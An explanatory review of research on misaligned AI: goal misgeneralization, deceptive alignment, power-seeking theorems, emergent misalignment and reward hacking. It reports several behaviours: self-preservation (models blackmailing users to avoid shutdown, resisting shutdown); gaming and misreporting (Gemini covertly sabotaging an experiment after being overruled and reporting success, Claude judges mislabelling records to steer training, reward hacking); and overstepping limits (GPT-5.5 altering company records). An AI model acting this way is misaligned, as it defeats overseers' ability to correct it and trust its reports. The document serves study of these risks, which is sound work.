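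Another of their cases involved no further training of the language model. They gave DeepMind's Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer asked the user for each value before answering. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" The examples were consistent both with asking only when something was unknown and with always asking.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the effect, and they point out that such examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

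### Evidence from newer experiments

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question more systematically, though still with small maze agents. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a different target object in each stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

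Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices in these mazes, and could then predict which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents that were simply lost should have shown no such pattern, and nothing in training had required this consistency. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, and reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably. This matters for language models because developers also train them in several stages.

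It is hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The clearest demonstration in language models is artificial. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters about equally often on multiple-choice questions labeled either A or B. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers.

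Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions with label B. The model could still answer them, but it had adopted Alice's refusals because the reward selected for Alice. Barzdukas and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In a further experiment, they labelled tasks with years, and a model trained on tasks labelled 2025 underperformed on those labelled 2026 and 2027.

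They also prove that training does not always leave the odds between equally good goals unchanged. Under ordinary gradient ascent on a mixture of fixed policies, the policies that earn less than the maximum reward die out, but among those that earn the maximum, whichever starts with the most weight gains on the others. A slight initial leaning toward red things rather than doors could therefore grow during training, even though pursuing red things never earned more reward.

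Barzdukas and colleagues built the two characters into the model, so their experiment shows what reinforcement learning does with such a mixture but not whether ordinary training creates one. Two less direct results suggest that ordinary training sometimes creates something similar. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a useless key beside one of two equally good routes swayed an agent's behaviour and lowered its success rate, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned to behave safely in response to a style of writing rather than to the harmfulness of the request. Such a model could refuse a harmful request from a safety tester who writes formally but help an ordinary user who makes the same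 request with typos.

### Learned optimization and deceptive alignment

The discussion so far has been about behaviour, but Hubinger and colleagues also claim that a trained network might internally be an optimizer. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. The training procedure is an optimizer, because it searches for weights that earn a high reward.

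In that case there are two objectives. The base objective is what training selects for, usually expected reward. The learned objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the mesa-objective, is what the network uses to choose between actions. They compare training to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about food, friendship and comfort, and who sometimes decide not to have children.

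They offer a simple model of why training might produce a network that searches. Suppose a system faces N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training has a total effort P to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on giving the network the ability to do an amount x of searching for itself, and the rest on tuning the network for each situation separately. The total effort that benefits any one situation is then

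(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among N kinds of situation, but the network can apply all of its own search to whichever one it meets. An extra unit of search is therefore worthwhile as long as it uses up less than N units of tuning. That condition may fail with ten kinds of situation but would almost always hold with a million. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a toy model with questionable simplifications, but it suggests that general-purpose agents are more likely to search than systems built for one narrow task.

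The most troubling possibility that "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well in training because doing so serves a different learned objective later. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid five times. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's learned objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the agent goes to B in either of them, training permanently changes its objective to A. After those two runs, its weights no longer change. An agent that goes to A twice and then switches reaches B three times, while one that heads for B straight away reaches it only once.

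The argument that this could happen in a real system has five premises:

1. Training produces a network that searches for actions that serve a learned objective.
2. That objective differs from the base objective.
3. It extends beyond the current episode (one complete attempt at a task) and beyond later changes to the weights.
4. The network can model what training selects for.
5. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

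If all five premises hold, the system best serves its learned objective by behaving well in training, and its behaviour will change once the threat has gone. Hubinger and colleagues give the last three as the conditions for deceptive alignment. Each of the five is open to dispute.

#### Do networks search for ways to serve an objective?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay critical of the whole line of argument, treats goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour. On this view, a network learns many habits triggered by particular contexts, which people may or may not find convenient to summarize as a goal. A separate component that could pursue any goal it was given would be inefficient, because it would have to retain information useless for its task. Even a system with an explicit internal objective need not pursue it in any broad sense. The essay gives the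 example of a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more search, the planner would probably find odd plans that fool the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room, rather than a scheme to blackmail the management.

Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for this, saying that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. The two parts of the CoinRun agent also learned different substitutes for the intended goal, which fits the sceptical view better. But the argument can still hold without the strict form of its first premise. Deceptive alignment is dangerous because the system's behaviour depends on whether it expects correction, and a collection of habits could produce that too. Today's agents also compare possible plans in their chains of thought, where people can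 read them. This is a kind of search, though it doesn't show that the weights contain a fixed objective guiding it.

#### Would the learned objective differ from the reward?

The CoinRun result with 2% of the levels suggests that modest variety in training can remove a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues accept that varied training pushes the learned objective toward the intended one, but they give two reasons why the two might still differ. First, a substitute objective often takes less computation. A child who avoids pain directly needs far less reasoning than one who avoids stubbing a toe because it would slightly lower the chance of having descendants twenty years later. Second, a capable network may work out what training rewards before training has corrected its objective. Once it acts on that knowledge, it earns full reward, so training has no error left to correct.

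The first reason applies to any system with limited computing power. The second depends on the remaining premises, so it can't support the argument on its own.

#### Do networks have objectives that reach past the current episode?

The weakest part of this argument may be the assumption that the system cares about what happens after the current run. Training usually scores each attempt separately, so there is no obvious reward for concern about the next one. If the agent in the grid cared only about the current run, it would go to B at once and training would correct it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is not clear when training would favour longer-term objectives. They think the most likely case is a task that requires planning across episodes or has lasting consequences. That case is more likely now than it was in 2019 because developers want agents that can carry out long projects, although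 an agent can plan over a long project without having a goal that extends beyond it.

#### Do networks model their own training, and expect it to end?

Hubinger and colleagues were writing about future systems, but the evidence has since become fairly strong. In experiments on OpenAI's o3, the model's behaviour followed what it had learned about its grader, which shows that a model can act on such information. It is harder to judge whether models expect the threat of modification to end. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, but developers can study records of its use and train a later version differently. A model that expected checks to continue indefinitely would have no obvious moment to switch to pursuing its own goal.

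### What counting arguments can show

Even if a deceptively aligned network is possible, training might rarely produce one. A common reason for taking deceptive alignment seriously is a counting argument. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes the researcher Joe Carlsmith's version, which uses the word "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. He argues that a model needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward without scheming, while a schemer can earn it with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

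The essay replies with a parallel argument about ordinary learning. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Such networks generalize well, even though almost all the functions that fit those 992 answers get the other problems wrong. A counting argument would wrongly predict failure on new problems because, according to the essay, it treats every possibility as equally likely without a reason. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data, but ordinary training avoids such networks.

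According to the essay, Carlsmith finds a looser version of the argument more convincing: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. The essay raises the same objection to this version.

The objection succeeds against bare counting. A reader's comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the same point more constructively by saying that a counting argument is valid only when it is based on what neural networks tend to learn. But the addition example doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. New addition problems are much like the old ones, and arithmetic has one correct continuation, whereas a choice between goals arises in situations that differ from training in exactly the respect that training left open. The CoinRun agent generalized very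 well to new levels and still learned the wrong goal. However, only a few randomly placed coins were needed to improve the result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that systems learn wrong goals simply because there are more of them.

The essay also argues that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. Barzdukas and colleagues' model switched from answering to refusing when a single label changed, so networks can learn such behaviour. But the model learned this through deliberate imitation training, so the essay could still be right about what networks learn without such training.

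A developer can't tell from training scores alone which goal a system has learned. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motivation that could each produce the behaviour training favours. The model might seek influence over how it behaves in deployment, or something close to that, such as reward. It might seek that influence as a means to a further goal, as a schemer does. Or it might have a patchwork of motivations, more distant from that influence, that together happen to earn high reward.

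### Why many goals could lead to the same subgoals

A system with an unintended goal might just do something useless, as the CoinRun agent did. The concern about loss of control rests on a further argument, that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps against it. An agent could pursue these instrumental subgoals without valuing them for their own sake, because they help with nearly any other goal.

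Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this into mathematics. Their basic idea can be shown with four outcomes. An agent has two actions. One shuts it down, which is final. The other keeps it running and lets it choose among three outcomes, a, b and c, which are also final. Only the final outcome carries a reward, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The best policy chooses shutdown only if

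R(shutdown) > max{R(a), R(b), R(c)}

Each of the four rewards is equally likely to be the largest, and ties have probability zero, so shutdown has the largest reward in one case out of four. In the other three, the best policy avoids shutdown. If n outcomes are available to an agent that keeps running, the best policy avoids shutdown in n/(n + 1) of cases, or 99% for 99 outcomes. This calculation doesn't assume that the agent has an instinct for survival. Avoiding shutdown is usually best because shutdown is only one of several possible outcomes.

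Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a given state as its average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most total reward the agent can obtain from state s onward, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The definition excludes R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't control it. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the state where the agent keeps running has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. Turner and colleagues prove that similar results hold in many environments where an agent can be shut down, because the options open to a running agent include a copy of the options open to a stopped one.

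#### Trained policies and random rewards

The obvious objection is that trained policies are not optimal and that their training rewards are not drawn at random. These are separate complaints with different replies.

The complaint about randomness has a partial answer. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the largest reward in 6 of them and another outcome gets it in 18, so the three-to-one ratio doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. But developers don't choose among the 24 assignments at random. If they give shutdown the largest reward when someone requests it, the best policy then is to shut down. Like the argument about schemers, this one counts possibilities, and it needs a reason to think that training picks among them without regard to shutdown. Goal misgeneralization offers a possible reason, since the goal a system ends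 up with may not be the one its developers intended.

The complaint about optimality is more serious. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies and left learned policies for future work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing a decision procedure's parameters can redirect it toward different outcomes. Many imperfect procedures meet this condition. Even so, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking from trained systems only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". A policy made up of habits may not optimize that function, and Turner, as described earlier, came to argue that reward mostly strengthens habits.

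A new instruction is enough to redirect a language-model agent toward a different goal. However, an instruction can also tell it to stop, and a model that has learned to follow instructions may obey no matter how many options it loses by stopping. The theorems are therefore a reason to look for agents that avoid shutdown or hold on to resources, but they provide no estimate of how common such agents are. In experiments that seem to test the prediction directly, language models resisted shutdown, but researchers have since traced some of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

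### Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from across the industry in simulated situations that gave them a motive to harm the people they worked for. In some, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and others involved corporate espionage and murder. The blackmail is what one would expect from the argument about instrumental subgoals. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against such behaviour in the original blackmail tests. The study uses new simulations to look for other failures in newer models.

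One scenario put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of running experiments at a fictional AI laboratory. The team planned to remove part of another model's ability to report on its own states. Gemini had objected on grounds of AI welfare, and the project lead had overruled it. In 20 runs, Gemini interfered with the experiment 19 times and concealed it 11 times. In one run, it made the procedure ineffective, reported a routine success, and admitted what it had done only when asked directly. In its reasoning text, it had compared ways of stopping the experiment and rejected cancelling it openly because the team would probably restart it.

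That is difficult to explain as a mistake, since the agent chose its method by how well it would work. Covert interference was also rare among the other models. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once in 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200, although many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

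A simpler experiment gives better evidence about causes. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction to help with either experiments meant to distress AI systems or mass surveillance. The judge only had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always "no". In the standard version, the researchers told the judge that records marked "no" would be used to train later models out of such refusals. In the reversed version, they told it that records marked "yes" would be used this way.

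Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of calls under the standard version and 16.7% under the reversed one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74.4% and 3.3%. The two versions used the same records and question and differed only in the stated consequence, so a judge that misunderstood the question should have done so about equally often in both. Confusion does seem to explain some of the errors. Mythos Preview still got 27.8% wrong when no consequence was stated, and a stricter definition of following instructions cut its errors in the standard version to 6.7%, though many of its other responses became refusals to answer. But when Lynch and colleagues let the models decline, some Claude models still gave the wrong answer, at rates of up to 26.7%.

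These results are relevant to whether a model can have aims beyond its current task. The judges sacrificed accuracy on their current task to influence how later models would behave, and some of Opus 4.8's reasoning described those models as future versions of itself. The results don't show deceptive alignment, because the prompt described the training consequence, the judges often stated their motive openly in their reasoning, and nothing indicates that their good behaviour in training was a pretence. Goal misgeneralization may be a better description. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse seriously harmful requests, and a model could have learned to protect such refusals everywhere, even when that means influencing training without permission, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude forbid.

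Models from other companies mislabelled far less often, between 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues had selected records that touched on values Claude models tend to defend, so the lower rates don't show that the other models are more trustworthy in general. The researchers also searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

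Another scenario fits less well with a single learned objective. A company founder asked an agent to send investors a misleading notice and then clean up the record of a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered company records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run it refused to send the notice, and in another it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and warned the investors, contrary to the founder's orders. One might expect this variation if details that came up during each run had triggered different habits.

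## How narrow training can lead to broad misbehaviour

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the training task. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. For example, a model trained to write faulty code may start giving dangerous advice about marriage.

Emergent misalignment differs from learning a wrong goal. The CoinRun agent competently pursued one unintended outcome, whereas a model with emergent misalignment may praise Nazis in one answer and lie about a simple fact in the next, with no goal that both answers serve. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

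If a model trained on bad medical advice then gives more bad medical advice, it has learned only its task, and its misbehaviour is not broad. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore require both the question and the harmful content to lie outside the subject of the training. They also exclude answers that got worse only because training made the model less capable.

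### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered only with code that had a security flaw. The requests never mentioned security. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

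The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or suggesting a contract killing to a user who was tired of her husband. The original GPT-4o gave none. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

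Several control experiments narrowed down the cause. Neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests had this effect, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. In the most informative control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone could not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply. Slipping a flaw into an unsuspecting user's program seems malicious in a way that supplying an example for a class does not.

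*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) partly overturned the result of this control. It confirmed that GPT-4.1 trained on the requested insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the same questions were worded like the training requests, including a note that the task was for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. Stating a good purpose in the training requests thus reduces emergent misalignment, but in some models a little remains and appears only when prompts resemble those requests.

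### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

The insecure-code dataset was deliberately bad, and few developers would train on it by accident. Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad behaviour. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in late 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied whether reward hacking has similar effects.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic researchers gave a pre-trained model synthetic documents with hints about how to manipulate rewards. They then trained it in real programming environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking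 in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) notes that this wider misbehaviour began after the model discovered the hacks.

MacDiarmid and colleagues measured misalignment with chat-like questions, tasks for agents, and realistic sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After they applied safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero on the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some of the agent tasks. Testing only conversations would have missed this remaining misalignment.

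*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in the study: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, for example that it may hack the tests, and leave this instruction out when they use the model. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the model has learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that permission to cheat breaks this association. Strict prompts against hacking increased the wider misalignment, according to the title of The Decoder's report. This fits the explanation, because a model that earns reward by hacking despite a ban is also learning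 to disobey.

Anthropic has started to use inoculation prompting in training Claude, but it has also found that in some cases more passes through the training data weakened the technique's effect.

### Strengthening a kind of character

The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment also relies on associations in pre-training text. A model trained on novels, arguments and forum posts has learned to continue the words of many kinds of people. Fine-tuning on bad answers may strengthen whatever internal representation it has of people who give bad answers, so that it also imitates the rest of their behaviour.

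A simplified model shows the logic. Suppose a language model behaves like a mixture of characters, where character k has share sₖ and would give answer y to request x with probability Pₖ(y | x). The model's overall probability of giving that answer is

P(y | x) = Σₖ sₖ · Pₖ(y | x)

If training updated the shares by Bayes' rule, each example would multiply each character's share by Pₖ(y | x) and then rescale the shares to add up to 1. Suppose a careful assistant starts with a share of 99% and writes insecure code 1% of the time, while a malicious character starts with 1% and writes it 80% of the time. One insecure example raises the malicious share to about 45%, and a second raises it to about 98%. But if the user asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it about equally often, so their shares would hardly change. The same reasoning applies to inoculation prompting. These numbers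 are only an illustration, because real fine-tuning adjusts a network rather than a list of characters, and these experiments used thousands of examples.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such representations inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction d to the network's activity h at one layer while the model runs:

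h → h + αd

Some features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when α was positive and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when α was negative. The strongest was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison.

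Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, and this too produced emergent misalignment. A reward carries much less information than a full written answer, so they infer that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had. References to taking on a "bad boy" persona appeared in some of these models' chains of thought.

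*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

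Steering is good evidence that these features affect behaviour, since the researchers changed nothing else, but it is weaker evidence that they represent characters. That interpretation comes from the texts that activate the features, and many of the ten strongest features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm or satire. If there is a character, it seems to be made up of several parts, because different features led to different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature could produce errors.

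### Whether a broad change is simply easier to learn

A rival account explains broad misbehaviour without appealing to characters. A model trained on bad medical advice can lower its training error by becoming harmful in general or only when the subject is medicine. For the narrow solution, it has to learn the condition as well as the behaviour. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training ends up with the broad solution because it is more efficient and more stable. They also found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal activity.

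Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. Such differences shrank as they sampled more answers, and they found no run that was meaningfully better in this way. This would be expected if the broad solution is easier to reach. However, they varied only the learning-rate schedule, for one model and one dataset, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

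The two accounts are partly compatible, since a ready-made representation of a villain could make the broad solution easy. They differ on whether training on different kinds of bad data strengthens the same thing, and the evidence now weighs against a single shared character.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. When models were instead instructed to act evil, the correlation varied widely between models and averaged close to zero. The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance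 predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged results over groups of questions and reported the network layer that gave the best result.

Changing only the format of the data, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In the model Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%.

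These results are consistent with a character that appears in some contexts and not others, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own findings. They are hard to explain if the model has simply become evil.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another, at best partial, explanation: narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. But Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a model that had only been pre-trained, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Zhang and colleagues also found that misaligned models usually scored differently from the pre-trained models they came from, so fine-tuning had not just returned them to an earlier state.

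### Remedies that hide the problem

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. When they mixed good and bad data, misalignment became visible only once 25% to 75% of the data was bad, depending on the subject. But the toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% was bad, which suggested that the model had changed before the tests could detect it.

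Dubiński and colleagues found that such tests can miss misalignment that appears when prompts resemble the training data. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the coding data, the rate was 25.0%. With 20% insecure code, the rate for answers in that form was 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the 20% that involved fish were poisonous. The model gave harmless answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

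Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions in the coding format, though still about ten times the rate without that format.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness in their experiments. The inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour back, and harmless prompts that resembled it, or even prompts with the opposite meaning, sometimes did too. The effect was weaker in conditions closer to Anthropic's. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers rather than another model's, the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers instead of 21.6%. Training on reasoning as well as answers also weakened the effect. These differences may explain why inoculation worked better for Anthropic, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

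The speed of recovery may be partly an artefact of answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and then seemed to reverse it with only 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a model that had recovered could become misaligned again.

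### How far the effect reaches real systems

The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Their score is the increase in the rate r of a behaviour, as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

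A rise from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size did not explain the differences, although Betley and colleagues had found stronger effects in more capable models. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since its results on knowledge and reasoning tests fell by nearly seven percentage points. Qwen's near-zero score may be due to its unusual architecture, which prevented the fine-tuning method from modifying a large part of the network.

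Insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions across these models. It still increased discrimination (a score of 0.18), which those questions did not detect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

How far misalignment spreads depends on the training data as much as on the model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in an artificial dataset, misalignment spread less from tasks the model had not learned well to begin with. Most of the bad examples in this research came from other language models. When Wang and colleagues instead used incorrect answers written by people, the model became broadly misaligned only if it had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned beforehand. Zhang and colleagues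 trained models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site and found broad misalignment after training on either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers, though more after the downvoted ones. Some of the measured misalignment may therefore be general damage from fine-tuning rather than something the models learned from bad examples.

Reward hacking is the most relevant case for real systems, and attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have had mixed success. Golechha and colleagues, at AISI, repeated the approach with openly available models and programming tasks. The models consistently hacked their rewards, but in the experiments on inoculation, misalignment was rare on every test except one. The prompt that invited hacking produced the most misalignment on average, which seems to contradict Anthropic's findings. When a reader pointed this out, Golechha and colleagues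 agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports reward hacking without egregious misalignment when training used only reinforcement learning. The hints that Anthropic's model read beforehand may therefore have contributed to its wider misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got an intermediate result. Their model, trained to hack real coding tasks, scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

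The model that Anthropic deliberately trained on hackable environments in 2026 appeared aligned whenever there was no clear grader and no reward to gain from misbehaving, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Its misbehaviour had spread from cheating on tests to far more serious acts, but those acts were consistently a means to a high score. This pattern therefore counts as deviation, unlike scattered villainous answers, and is closer to a learned goal than to the diffuse behaviour that Betley and colleagues described.

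Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to its own incidents in 2026. The experiment also suggests that such a model could be hard to recognize. The model in the experiment misbehaved in every simulated incident, yet Qi and colleagues found it very hard to detect a problem with ordinary alignment tests.

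## Changes that arise during long runs and among many agents

A model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends, but an agent running on the model can still change. The policy π(a | h) depends on the history h, which grows with every step. It includes the agent's earlier actions and may also include notes from past tasks, messages from other agents, or tools and instructions that the agent has written for itself. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently. A change in h alone can cause drift, which is a gradual change in a system's behaviour during use.

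An agent's earlier actions affect its later ones because language models learn in pre-training to continue whatever pattern a text contains. In a made-up example, suppose an agent skips a tedious check 5% of the time when its record contains no skipped checks, and each skip doubles the odds of another. After four skips, it will skip the next check 46% of the time. A real agent might instead notice its lapses and correct them.

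### Drift away from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals called for different shares, so the researchers could judge the agent by its trades rather than by what it wrote about its aims. If φ is the share of the available budget that an agent invests in line with its assigned goal, the drift score is

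GD = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

The baseline is an undisturbed run of the same agent. An agent that invests 80% in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test scores 0.2.

In one setting, news articles and emails from stakeholders argued for a goal other than the assigned one but didn't order a change. With a plain system prompt, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift significantly.

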